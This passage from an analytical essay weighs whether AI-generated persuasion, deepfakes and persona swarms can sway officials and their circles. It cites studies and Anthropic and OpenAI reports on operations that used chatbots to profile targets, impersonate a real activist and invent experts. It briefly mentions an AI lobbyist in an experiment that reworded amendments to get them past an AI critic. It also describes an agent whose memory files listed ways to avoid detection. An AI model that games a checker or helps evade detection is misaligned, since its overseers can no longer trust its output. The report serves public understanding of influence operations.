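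These figures include only the AI content that somebody recognised. A well-written email from a made-up economist is harder to notice than a strange video of a president. Simon and Altay accept that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

The cost comparison also covers only the cost of single images, recordings and videos. Hiring an actor to record one message is cheap, but hiring people to keep up hundreds of conversations for six months is expensive, and AI agents could do that work instead. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside the four financial scams in the database, arguing that a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing, while realism adds little to political falsehoods because they succeed mainly with people who already agree with them. Deceiving a minister's adviser looks more like a scam than a campaign meme, because the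 operator has one target, who may not want to believe the story.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the warnings about automated lobbying, agrees with the sceptics about mass misinformation. In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, he wrote that the review of 78 cases "tracks with my analysis". His two positions conflict only if one assumes that what failed to sway voters would also fail to sway the people around an official.

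### Stronger models and the sceptics' replies

Evidence from the 2024 elections covers only the models available at the time. Some of the sceptics' claims about what AI could not do have since become outdated, and the sceptics have changed parts of their argument in response. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote that language models held no direct information about their users, and that this severely limited personalised persuasion. By 2025 Simon and Altay acknowledged that chatbots had begun to remember users' preferences, and that models could guess people's location and occupation from their Reddit posts. They now put more weight on how hard it is to get a tailored message to the right person and make that person pay attention.

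They also suggested in 2025 that language models might persuade best when the facts were on their side. Three experiments on 2,724 Americans, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), weaken that reassurance. In the title of a 2026 essay, Simon called AI "a worryingly-good persuader" but still advised readers not to panic yet. The title concedes more about what the models can do than the 2025 paper did, but the advice is the same.

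Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers behind the 2024 review of exposure, also remains sceptical. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write that fears about AI are "likely to outstrip reality" and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. But they expect AI to matter for actors with few resources, who can now monitor people and produce content more easily. Such actors also gained the most in the invented campaign against 20 officials.

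The supply of synthetic material has grown. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) describes it as prevalent across most social media sites and online platforms. According to the 2023 argument, people's consumption of falsehood will not rise at the same rate. Researchers may struggle to check this, since the most effective uses of AI are often the least visible. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* says that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 US midterms may not become known until 2027 or later. It gives the example of Trump's 2016 campaign, which appeared to neglect data but was later found to have relied on it heavily.

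### Officials and the people they know

The sceptics wrote about electorates, but their reasoning about trusted sources may apply even better to officials. Lobbying depends on relationships, and a legislator who hears from the same lobbyists, colleagues and interest groups year after year can stop seeing anyone who lies. Staff read most messages before the legislator does. Rival lobbyists also have good reason to point out a false claim, as competing news outlets do. Simon and Altay write that it would be "a death sentence" for most news sources to use AI to mislead and be exposed by competitors.

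A simple rule captures the deterrent. Leaving conscience and the law aside, a lie pays only if

gain from the lie > chance of discovery × value of what the liar would lose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lobbyist's access to officials is worth $300,000 a year and should last another ten years, for a total of $3 million. If there is a 20% chance that an official discovers a lie and cuts off that access, the expected loss is $600,000, so the lie is worth telling only if it gains the lobbyist more than that. Someone using a persona created yesterday has nothing to lose, so the threat of exclusion is no deterrent, but nobody has a reason to trust the persona either. Officials generally believe only people they can punish, which is probably the best reason to think that mass-produced text will not have much influence on them.

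The protection fails if an operator can build trust with little work and then exploit it. Jia Tan gained the trust of the xz project and exploited it, but only after more than two years of useful work. In the invented campaign, software cut the human work of cultivating one associate from 13 hours to 52 minutes, so an operator whose persona is exposed loses less than an hour's work. However, weekly emails alone may not win an adviser's confidence, and a persona that has to appear in person takes far more work.

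Punishment also doesn't stop an old friend who believes a false story from passing it on. Officials receive other messages, such as constituents' letters, from people they don't know, and aides may judge those partly by who the writer claims to be.

The possibility that matters most here is that chatbots could pose as real people, form relationships at scale and then feed their contacts misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned this in a footnote, but called it "entirely speculative at the moment" and did not discuss it further. In 2025 Simon and Altay, writing about relationships between people and AI, pointed out that even spouses rarely persuade each other to adopt new political views, and that users of companion chatbots remain aware that they are dealing with a machine. Neither point is very reassuring in this case, because someone deceived by a persona does not know it is a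 machine, and the operator may only need to change an adviser's belief about a fact, such as whether a rule will close a factory, rather than the adviser's politics. People often accept facts like that from acquaintances.

### How societies might adapt

Supporters of the second argument accept that fakes may work at first but predict that people will change their behaviour. They describe several ways this could happen.

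People may rely more on sources they already know. Simon and Altay expect that doubts about online material will make people more selective rather than suspicious of everything. According to a digest of a working paper, *Trusted News Sites May Benefit From AI Generated Fakes*, reputable outlets may gain subscribers who do not want to sort through the fakes. An official acting similarly would trust a surprising claim only after calling a familiar colleague on a number the office already had.

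People can also get into the habit of checking. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false. *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance* reports interviews with 45 news users in Mexico, the United States and Britain in 2024. They thought AI partly made an old problem easier to create and partly introduced a new one, because its audio and video are lifelike. The participants were all digitally engaged, and their awareness of fakes doesn't show that they could spot one.

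Penalties can discourage imitators. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden asked them not to vote. The magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The US communications regulator fined the political consultant behind it $6 million, and PolitiFact noted that the stunt was not repeated. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational risks. These people all have reputations and careers to protect, whereas a foreign intelligence officer working through a persona does not risk a fine from an American regulator.

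Finally, AI can help people check information. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that millions of people now use chatbots to look up election information. According to Hvylya's *Anti-Social Media*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that language models tend to move public opinion back towards expert consensus. An aide could ask a model to trace a claim to its origin, or to look for signs that ten submissions came from one author. But deceivers can use the same tools to test their work before sending it, much as the AI lobbyist in Dogra and colleagues' experiment revised its amendments to get them past an AI critic.

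### The precedent of altered photographs

Supporters of the adaptation argument often point to photography. As retouching spread in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, people worried that it would be used to deceive them. Kapoor and Narayanan write that a 1912 US bill would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent, but it died in the Senate. Photoshop later caused similar alarm, but photographs remained useful as evidence because people learned to consider who had taken a picture and who vouched for it. The same habit would help an aide who receives an impressive report from a stranger.

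The precedent offers limited comfort because adaptation has never been complete. Crude edits and pictures taken out of context still misled people in 2024, more than a century after that bill. Adaptation also took decades, while AI models improve from month to month. It depended on institutions that could vouch for pictures, such as news organizations, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point to the drastic fall in journalism's revenues over the past 20 years.

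Private deception differs from a doctored photograph in two further ways. Thousands of people see a published picture, and any of them may recognise the original, whereas only one person may read a message to an adviser. Someone who doubts a photograph also has to ask somebody else about it, but an AI persona can respond to doubts with more invented detail.

Schroeder and colleagues, by contrast, describe how print, broadcasting and the internet each changed who held political power. Societies adapted to all three in the sense that they kept functioning, but some groups lost influence.

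Adaptation also takes work. Simon, Altay and Mercier credit journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals with keeping misinformation rare in rich democracies, but such people are under pressure. *Misinformed about misinformation* reports that since 2016 governments have used misinformation laws to arrest or imprison more than 120 journalists, and that American academic institutions have closed after lawsuits over their research on the subject. Simon and Altay concede that underreacting to AI may do more harm in the long run than overreacting.

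Caution has drawbacks even when it prevents deception. The studies that found people good at spotting false news also found them too sceptical of true news. An aide who answers only familiar contacts is harder to fool, but small charities and constituents without connections have more trouble getting through, while established lobbyists keep their access. An office that works this way could understand its constituents even less well than the congressional survey found.

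## The case that trust will erode faster than institutions respond

Researchers who hold the third position argue that abundant fabrication makes people doubt things that are true, and that laws, platforms and public bodies react too slowly to prevent it. They say this doubt can arise even if nobody believes a particular lie. If an aide stops answering strangers, sceptics can count that as adaptation because the aide is harder to fool, but these researchers count it as part of the damage.

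### Why doubt spreads to genuine material

People trust video partly because it used to be slow and expensive to fake. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reports the philosopher Don Fallis's argument that videos will carry less information if fakes become cheap. In *Seeing is not believing*, Fallis adds that nobody has the time and energy to verify everything, so people need some sources they can trust without checking. Officials need such sources more than most people because they must take positions on subjects they barely know.

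*Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) discusses a related argument by the philosopher Regina Rini that recordings act as a backstop for what people tell each other, because anyone who might be recorded has a reason to tell the truth. If recordings no longer settle who said what, a lobbyist caught lying on tape can deny having said it. That would weaken the threat of exclusion, which sceptics argue keeps lobbyists honest.

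In a hypothetical example, a reader checks every letter, report and recording for signs of forgery, and 90% of genuine items pass, but so do 60% of fakes. The more fakes there are in circulation relative to genuine items, the less the reader should trust any item, even if it passes the check.

| Share of items that are fake | Chance that an item that passes is genuine | Chance that an item that fails is genuine |
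|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 96% |
| 5% | 97% | 83% |
| 20% | 86% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |

Suppose a reader's checks pass 90% of genuine items and 60% of fakes. When 5% of 1,000 items are fake, 855 genuine items and 30 fakes pass, so 97% of the items that pass are genuine. When half are fake, 450 genuine items and 300 fakes pass, and the figure drops to 60%, although the reader is just as careful and the genuine items are just as good. If the reader acts only on items that are at least 90% likely to be genuine, they will ignore every item once fakes make up more than about 14% of the total. Just past that point, they are ignoring about 860 genuine items in every 1,000. A reader who believes a genuine item anyway is right partly by luck. *Real Fakes*, a philosophy paper on online misinformation, makes the similar point that fakes can interfere with knowledge even when they don't cause a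 false belief.

A 60% pass rate for fakes is plausible. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, cites a study in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their ability. Mugglehead reported on another experiment, in which 77% of participants mistook ChatGPT's writing for a person's.

A second check, such as phoning the supposed sender, could restore the reader's confidence. Suppose it confirms 95% of genuine items and 5% of fakes. If the two checks are independent, an item that passes both is 97% likely to be genuine, even when half of all items are fake. But in an office that receives 200 items a day, 150 would pass the first check and need a call. At ten minutes each, the calls would take 25 hours of staff time a day.

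*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) accepts that deepfakes may lead people to believe more false recordings but argues that the threat to knowledge might still be negligible. The table supports this as long as fakes are rare, since a reader loses almost nothing when 1% of what they see is fake. The share of fakes also differs between channels. It might be half in unsolicited email and close to zero in messages from a colleague of ten years, in which case an official would have reason to distrust strangers rather than everyone.

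### The liar's dividend

When people doubt recordings, anyone embarrassed by a genuine one can more easily dismiss it as fake. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called this benefit the liar's dividend. In the illustration, when 5% of items are fake, a politician's claim that a damaging recording is fake has a 3% chance of being true. When half are fake, the chance is 40%, and the denial sounds reasonable.

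Chesney and Citron point out that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, because people who know how convincing fakes can be are more willing to believe that a real recording is fake. Anyone who warns about AI fakes therefore also helps liars a little. An accused person's supporters get an excuse to ignore the evidence, and news organisations may hesitate to publish real footage for fear that it is fake. Chesney and Citron expect that if truth becomes a matter of opinion, the people whose opinions are most prominent will gain power, which benefits authoritarian leaders.

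The same tactic could work on a single official. A whistleblower might give a regulator a genuine recording in which a manager admits to falsifying a safety test, and the company might reply that the recording is AI-generated. The denial succeeds if it makes the regulator hesitate until after the company's licence comes up for renewal, even if the regulator doesn't believe it. It is less useful when other evidence exists, such as the test data or a second witness. Experiments could test how well the tactic works on voters.

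### When real crowds look fake

A synthetic consensus can shift people's beliefs even when the individual claims are disputed, according to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*. But once people know that an operator can fake a crowd, real crowds lose influence too. In the earlier calculation, five independent reports raised an official's estimate that a rule would close factories from 20% to 89%. Suppose the five reports are honest, but after reading them the official thinks it equally likely that one operator invented them all. The estimate rises only to about 54%, the average of 89% and 20%, which is slightly more than two trusted independent reports would produce.

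Individuals also come under suspicion. Schroeder and colleagues expect some people to mistake real users for bots, and others to make the accusation deliberately to discredit someone. The right-hand column of the table shows how often a sincere accusation would be wrong. When 5% of items are fake, 83% of the items that fail the check are genuine, so an office that discarded every letter that failed the check would mostly be discarding letters from real constituents. The proportion is highest when fakes are rare, so exaggerated alarm can itself do damage. Some operators may want investigators to expose them, because news of one fake campaign makes people doubt genuine ones.

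Schroeder and colleagues think fear and uncertainty can drive people into private groups. These can be safer and give people more context, but members may see fewer opposing views, and private moderators decide what they can say. On public platforms, both users and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which would shift attention from ordinary people to celebrities, politicians and big brands. Schroeder and colleagues accept that this could be an improvement if people turn to accountable news outlets. They also expect platforms to step in before too many users leave, because their revenue depends on engagement, but probably not to remove the swarms altogether.

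Both changes would narrow the range of people an official hears from. A health minister who might once have learned about a failing hospital from a nurse's widely shared post would more likely hear the hospital's own account from its lobbyist. Private groups may not be safe from deception either, because members lower their guard and a fake persona that gets in can exploit that.

### Separate audiences and mutual suspicion

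Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other political side, as distinct from disagreement over policy. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to tailor misleading information to each community's language, culture and emotions, so that groups form different pictures of reality and find it harder to agree on anything. Chesney and Citron imagine two fake videos in a place where relations between the police and residents are tense. One shows an officer using racial slurs and shooting an unarmed person, and the other shows a community leader calling for violence against the police. An operator could show each audience the video that confirms its fears. Corrections might not reach these audiences. Chesney and Citron cite a study of Facebook users which found that people who consumed false stories almost never read fact-checks of them.

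Suspicion could divide people even if neither side fell for a fake. Suppose supporters of two parties apply the same check as before, and each group believes 5% of its own side's material is fake but half of the other side's is. Each group will be 97% confident in an item from its own side that passes the check, but only 60% confident in one from the other side. A genuine petition or recording would therefore convince one group and leave the other in doubt. Each side could also dismiss the other's popularity as manufactured. Schroeder and colleagues fear that, at the extreme, coordinated doubts about electoral commissions, courts and statistics offices could make people willing to accept "emergency" measures such as postponing an election.

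Singh and Jagolinzer (2026), in *Cognitive manipulation and AI will shape disinformation in 2026*, write that manipulators already use psychological profiling and emotional triggers to fuel polarisation. Swarms would not necessarily have that effect, since the outcome depends partly on what the operator wants. Schroeder and colleagues also expect them to fake agreement across party lines, which would make the two sides look closer than they are.

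### Epistemic security

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a society's epistemic security as its ability to reliably avert threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute and assess reliable information. Those processes include journalism, scientific research and messaging apps. By this definition, a society can become less secure without any increase in lying, for example if its local newspapers close.

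Seger (2023) argued in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* that people who work on global catastrophic risks (GCRs) should prioritize epistemic security, because societies need more of it than they used to in order to handle the crises they face. The argument does not assume that the present situation is dire or that the threats will get much worse. Evidence that misinformation is rare doesn't refute it, because the claim is about what a society needs. The claim is also hard to test, since there is no obvious way to measure how much epistemic security is enough.

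Bank runs show that a rumour can do harm even among people who doubt it. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) recounts how false rumours about the British lender Metro Bank circulated on WhatsApp in 2019 and customers withdrew money although the bank was solvent. A falling share price made the rumours plausible. A customer who thinks such a rumour is false still has a reason to withdraw, because other customers may believe it and a bank cannot pay everyone at once. Seger also describes how, before the 2024 Southport riots in England, official reporting of an act of violence was delayed and invented stories about the perpetrator's identity spread in the absence of official information.

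In September 2025 the think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security brought together 30 experts to work through four imagined crises. In one, hostile states gradually undermine confidence in British banks. When small but real thefts from accounts come to light, people see them as evidence of a cover-up, and deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to the panic. The Treasury then gives one bank emergency support, a sensible decision that makes the panic worse because the public takes it as proof that the system is collapsing. The exercise shows how several failures could combine, but not how likely that is.

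*Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) concludes that epistemic security is becoming "ever more difficult to defend". The experts in the project it describes found no single remedy. They identified seven areas for government action, including local news, cybersecurity and crisis procedures for online platforms, but most of the proposed work would take years.

### The argument about pace

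Attackers can change tactics much faster than governments can respond. Schroeder and colleagues write that AI agents could run thousands of experiments an hour to find which messages work. Legislatures take months or years to pass a law, and an investigation may finish long after the decision it concerns has been made. Chesney and Citron describe fakes timed to appear the day before an election or during a summit, when even a quick correction could come too late.

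Evidence of harm also arrives slowly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable.

Bengio and colleagues found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world or more effective there than human-made content. They add that distributing content often costs more than producing it, as sceptics also argue. But they also found that several expected defences perform poorly. Labelling AI-generated content has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived as anyone else. Deepfake detectors do about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on standard tests.

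The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the same dilemma. It notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and that traditional policymaking has not kept up. It also cites an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) assessment of 23 countries, in which strategies against disinformation were still the exception. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres advised governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026).

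These warnings are less independent than they look. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, co-wrote the *Science* article on swarms. Many other experts contributed to the three documents, but agreement among the documents should still count for less than agreement among three unconnected groups.

Some politicians and platforms that could respond may prefer not to. Schroeder and colleagues write that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of manipulative information, and may not want to restrict tools that help their own campaigns. A politician who fears a damaging recording also stands to gain from the liar's dividend. Platforms have a similar conflict of interest, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. A faster response is not always better, however.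 Schroeder and colleagues also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

Comparing how fast attackers and institutions adapt can exaggerate the attackers' advantage. A law that bans a type of conduct doesn't need rewriting every time the technique changes. For example, a ban on impersonating public officials, which Chesney and Citron consider compatible with American free speech law, could cover a cloned voice as well as a false badge. An operator who is cultivating 15 people around a minister also can't learn much in an hour. The argument about pace applies best to public campaigns, where attackers get constant feedback, and to defences, such as detection software, that have to recognise each new technique.

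### What would count against this view

Supporters of this view can fit almost any result to it. If studies find no harm, they can reply that the evidence lags behind events. If trust falls, they can blame AI, although Schroeder and colleagues themselves say that trust in the media, science and government was already declining sharply before AI swarms became possible. Alarm about propaganda is old, too. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) opens with a 1938 passage in which the historian C. L. R. James writes that people of earlier times lied just as fluently and brazenly.

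Several observations would nevertheless count against the view:

- Trust in accurate reports from established news outlets holds steady or rises as synthetic material becomes more common. Schroeder and colleagues already mention renewed interest in accountable journalism.
- Politicians who dismiss genuine recordings as fake lose as much support as those who admit the recordings are real.
- People who see more fabricated political material do not come to dislike the other side more than similar people who see less of it.
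- Fakes remain rare in the channels that officials use, or digital signatures make checking so quick that a larger share does little harm.
- Governments and platforms increasingly stop operations before the targets act on them.

The claims can also fail separately. Denials might work for politicians, for instance, while polarisation stays the same and governments respond in time.

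## What documented operations against decision-makers and their circles achieved

AI companies, journalists and security researchers have exposed operations in which operators used AI to study, imitate or deceive officials or people who might influence them. The operators could produce the material they needed, and some reached real people under false names. In one case a politician reacted publicly to an event the operators had staged. None of the published accounts shows an official deciding differently as a result, although in several cases outsiders cannot know.

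### Files on officials and their contacts

Influencing an official through other people requires knowing who those people are. Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, an archive at Vanderbilt University, describes how GoLaxy, a Chinese company aligned with the state, harvests data, builds detailed profiles and uses AI to spread propaganda. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that the company had files on at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

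Nobody has shown publicly that GoLaxy used those files to approach a lawmaker or an aide. The campaigns the newspaper described were in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and the company denied having specially collected data on US officials. Such files are also common in politics, since lobbyists keep notes on what members of Congress want and whom they listen to. The files suggest that GoLaxy was interested in Congress, but they are not evidence that it could get a response from an aide.

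An operation linked to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) went beyond compiling files. Anthropic found a single operator using Claude to run a persona called "Deadshot", whose standing instructions were to help dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, a Sunni Islamist movement, around the world. The company connected the operation with high confidence to UAE government officials. The work had five parts:

- The operator profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists.
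- Claude helped compile dossiers on UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.
- The operator ghost-wrote testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council, and made sure that neither speech mentioned the UAE.
- A front organisation copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human rights reports that the state had written.
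- About 300 fake influencer accounts spread the operation's messages.

The operator impersonated a real Sudanese human rights organisation to make diplomats believe that testimony serving one side in the war came from independent local witnesses. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) reports that UN experts and others have accused the UAE of supporting the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, and that the UAE denies this.

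Anthropic's report is inconsistent about whether the ghost-written testimony was delivered. Its list of trends mentions testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but its account of the case says the company cannot confirm that any of the testimony or dossiers reached their intended audiences. The second version is safer, because Anthropic can see someone write a speech with Claude but cannot see who later reads it out. The dossiers did not silence the UN, since according to Al-Monitor, a UN fact-finding mission said a week before Anthropic's report appeared that private entities operating from the UAE and other countries had helped to supply the Rapid Support Forces.

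Private messages show whom an official trusts better than anything on the public record. According to Anthropic, the Russian-speaking espionage group that automated its phishing also took over people's WhatsApp accounts by linking them to its own software. It suppressed read receipts so that the owners would not notice, and copied their conversations in bulk. At least two former high-level Ukrainian officials were among the targets. Someone with those conversations could imitate the officials' friends very convincingly, but Anthropic does not report that the group tried this.

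A Chinese-speaking operator used Claude to find and cultivate intermediaries who could report on Uyghur units in Syria's new army. China regards these units as terrorist groups. The operator collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and had Claude turn them into profiles of people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect, translated the replies as they came in and, in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, checked the approach for mistakes. The operator offered people money to report on the units. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

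The purpose was to obtain information and the targets were soldiers, but the same steps would help someone looking for an indebted friend of a minister. AI replaced a linguist and probably several analysts, but a person still chose the targets and ran the conversations.

### Impersonating people the target knows

An impostor can exploit trust that someone else has already built. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that senators, governors and business executives had received texts and calls from someone claiming to be Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Some heard a voice like hers, and officials suspected the caller had used AI to imitate it. Wiles told associates that someone had hacked the contacts on her phone. One message asked a member of Congress for a list of people the president might pardon. Some recipients became suspicious when the caller asked questions about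 Donald Trump that Wiles could have answered.

A few weeks later, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to a State Department cable obtained by The Washington Post, the impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing. The account contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. A US official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

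The two impostors got prominent people to listen, which a made-up economist would find very difficult. But an impostor who clones a voice does not gain the real person's memories, and the recipients of the Wiles calls could test the caller against what they knew about her. Sceptics would expect this, since officials deal mainly with people they know. The protection is weaker when an impostor has stolen the person's old messages or asks for something so routine that nobody thinks to check.

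Hackers can impersonate people by email without AI. The hacking group TA419, for example, posed as figures from AI policy in October 2026, but this is evidence about AI only if investigators can show that a model helped to write or plan the messages.

In the most thorough documented attempt to enter someone's circle with AI, operators impersonated an Iranian activist. Anthropic links the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and to the group's political front. The operators cloned the activist's Telegram account and told Claude in Persian that it was now that person. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style and then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

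The impersonation accounts sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages and wrote psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They worked through a shared AI agent whose memory files listed approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection, so the agent could continue without someone directing each session. Schroeder and colleagues attribute these features, among other properties, to AI swarms, although a committee of people still reviewed the operation's output.

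Anthropic does not report whether the contacts believed the headline, passed it on or acted on it. The case shows that AI can use a real person's public writing to hold conversations with people who know that person. Many legislators and advisers have published at least as much as the activist had. Their friends may be harder to fool, especially if they also meet regularly or talk on the phone.

### Invented experts and journalists

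Officials need experts they can cite, and an operator can try to supply them. The International Burke Institute presents itself as an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that ChatGPT accounts very likely originating in Russia had been promoting it. The institute's website offered a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia and claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI examined 36 articles linked to the listed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

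AI played a small part in this. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts and replies that advertised the website, and to design logos for a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI's models did not generate the articles, some of which appear to be machine translations of text by a Slavic speaker. One calls Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light.

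The institute appeared authoritative because it listed real scholars without their consent. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author who had not known that the site was using her name, and found others who had died before the institute was founded. Brandt, who used to direct the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list included at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute. Brandt adds that UNICEF denied being a partner. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank.

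Most of the posts got few views, although the Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. More important for officials, some online traces suggest that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. An adviser who met a representative at a conference might well look at the index later. An email to almost any of the listed experts would have revealed the problem, but an aide who only skimmed the website would have had little reason to send one.

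OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) described two more operations. In one, which it named Dark Clark, operators in Russia used an invented woman, Mia Clark, to run a research organisation called the Social Research Center. The centre claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. The operators hired real researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work, and the researchers apparently did not know who employed them. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026).

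Unlike invented personas, these researchers had real pasts and no secret to give away. The operators had to pay them, and AI did little to change that here. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and AI-made fakes were a minority of their work.

Dark Clark also produced the clearest reaction from a politician. The operators posed as a regional education authority in Peru and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to the operators, some schools complied and sent back photographs, and a Peruvian news outlet reported on one of the events. A Polish report about that event then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European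 Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

The information passed from the operators to schools, then to journalists in two countries and finally to the politician, and each recipient could honestly repeat what they had heard. The school event had taken place and only the reason given for it was false, so software that detects altered images would have found nothing wrong with a photograph of it. Still, it is a weak example of changing a politician's mind, because a far-right Polish politician may well have disliked Bandera's admirers already. Suggesting a ban is also much less than enacting one.

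Other parts of the campaign drew responses from officials. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a fake recording that circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied it. In Ecuador, the operators spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. A denial shows that officials noticed a claim and spent time on it, but not that they believed it, and in Bolivia they evidently did not.

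The operators' reports to their superiors are unreliable evidence of success. Lautman says some operators exaggerated results or took credit for things that had happened without them. OpenAI confirmed that articles about the school events had appeared. It could not establish whether Dark Clark belonged to Politology, a Russian influence network with roots in the organisation behind the 2016 Twitter campaign, although the operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about it.

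The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, used seven invented journalists to pitch articles to editors, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Most outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The activity looked like a company's campaign for a client, but OpenAI could not identify either.

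Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and has since removed their author pages. One of the personas posted on the American site Daily Kos, but in a community section that anyone can join and that staff do not review in advance. The articles drew little response from readers. NPR does not report that any official read or used them, but the lack of comments is poor evidence that none did, since a foreign ministry analyst who reads an article for work seldom comments on it.

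AI contributed more here than it did to Dark Clark. The operation used ChatGPT to polish long articles and help write the pitches. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who also studied the false stories about Zelenskyy, told NPR that a few years ago a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write text that legitimate outlets would publish.

Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told Michigan Public (2024) that AI did not help operators with their main problem, getting material in front of people in a credible way. The operators of 2026 addressed that problem by using the credibility of others, including scholars, schools, hired researchers and editors, which shows that an operator can gain trust without earning it. Most of their methods are older than language models. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found both October cases strikingly similar to complex operations from before AI. This supports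 the sceptics' claim that trust is harder to come by than text.

According to Anthropic, one Iranian state-aligned operation during the 2026 war attributed false claims to three well-known American think tanks, Brookings, RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. An official who trusts RAND may accept such a claim without looking for the original report.

### Officials as clients

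Governments and politicians can also benefit from these operations or buy them. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to run the output of a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, created. The broadcasts supported the country's government. The operator also prepared material for the presidency's spokesperson, tracked opposition politicians and forged documents from the defence ministry and the gendarmerie. When the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic does not say whether the spokesperson used any of the material or knew where it came from.

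An Istanbul technology company sold a platform in Malaysia with about a thousand fake accounts, a fake news site and invented dossiers on an opposition politician. The company also tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it succeeded. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, though Anthropic does not claim that the prime minister ordered them. If a politician's staff buy fake views without telling the politician, the politician may believe in support that does not exist. Fabricated comments sent to regulators can mislead officials in the same way.

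### Chatbots that repeat planted claims

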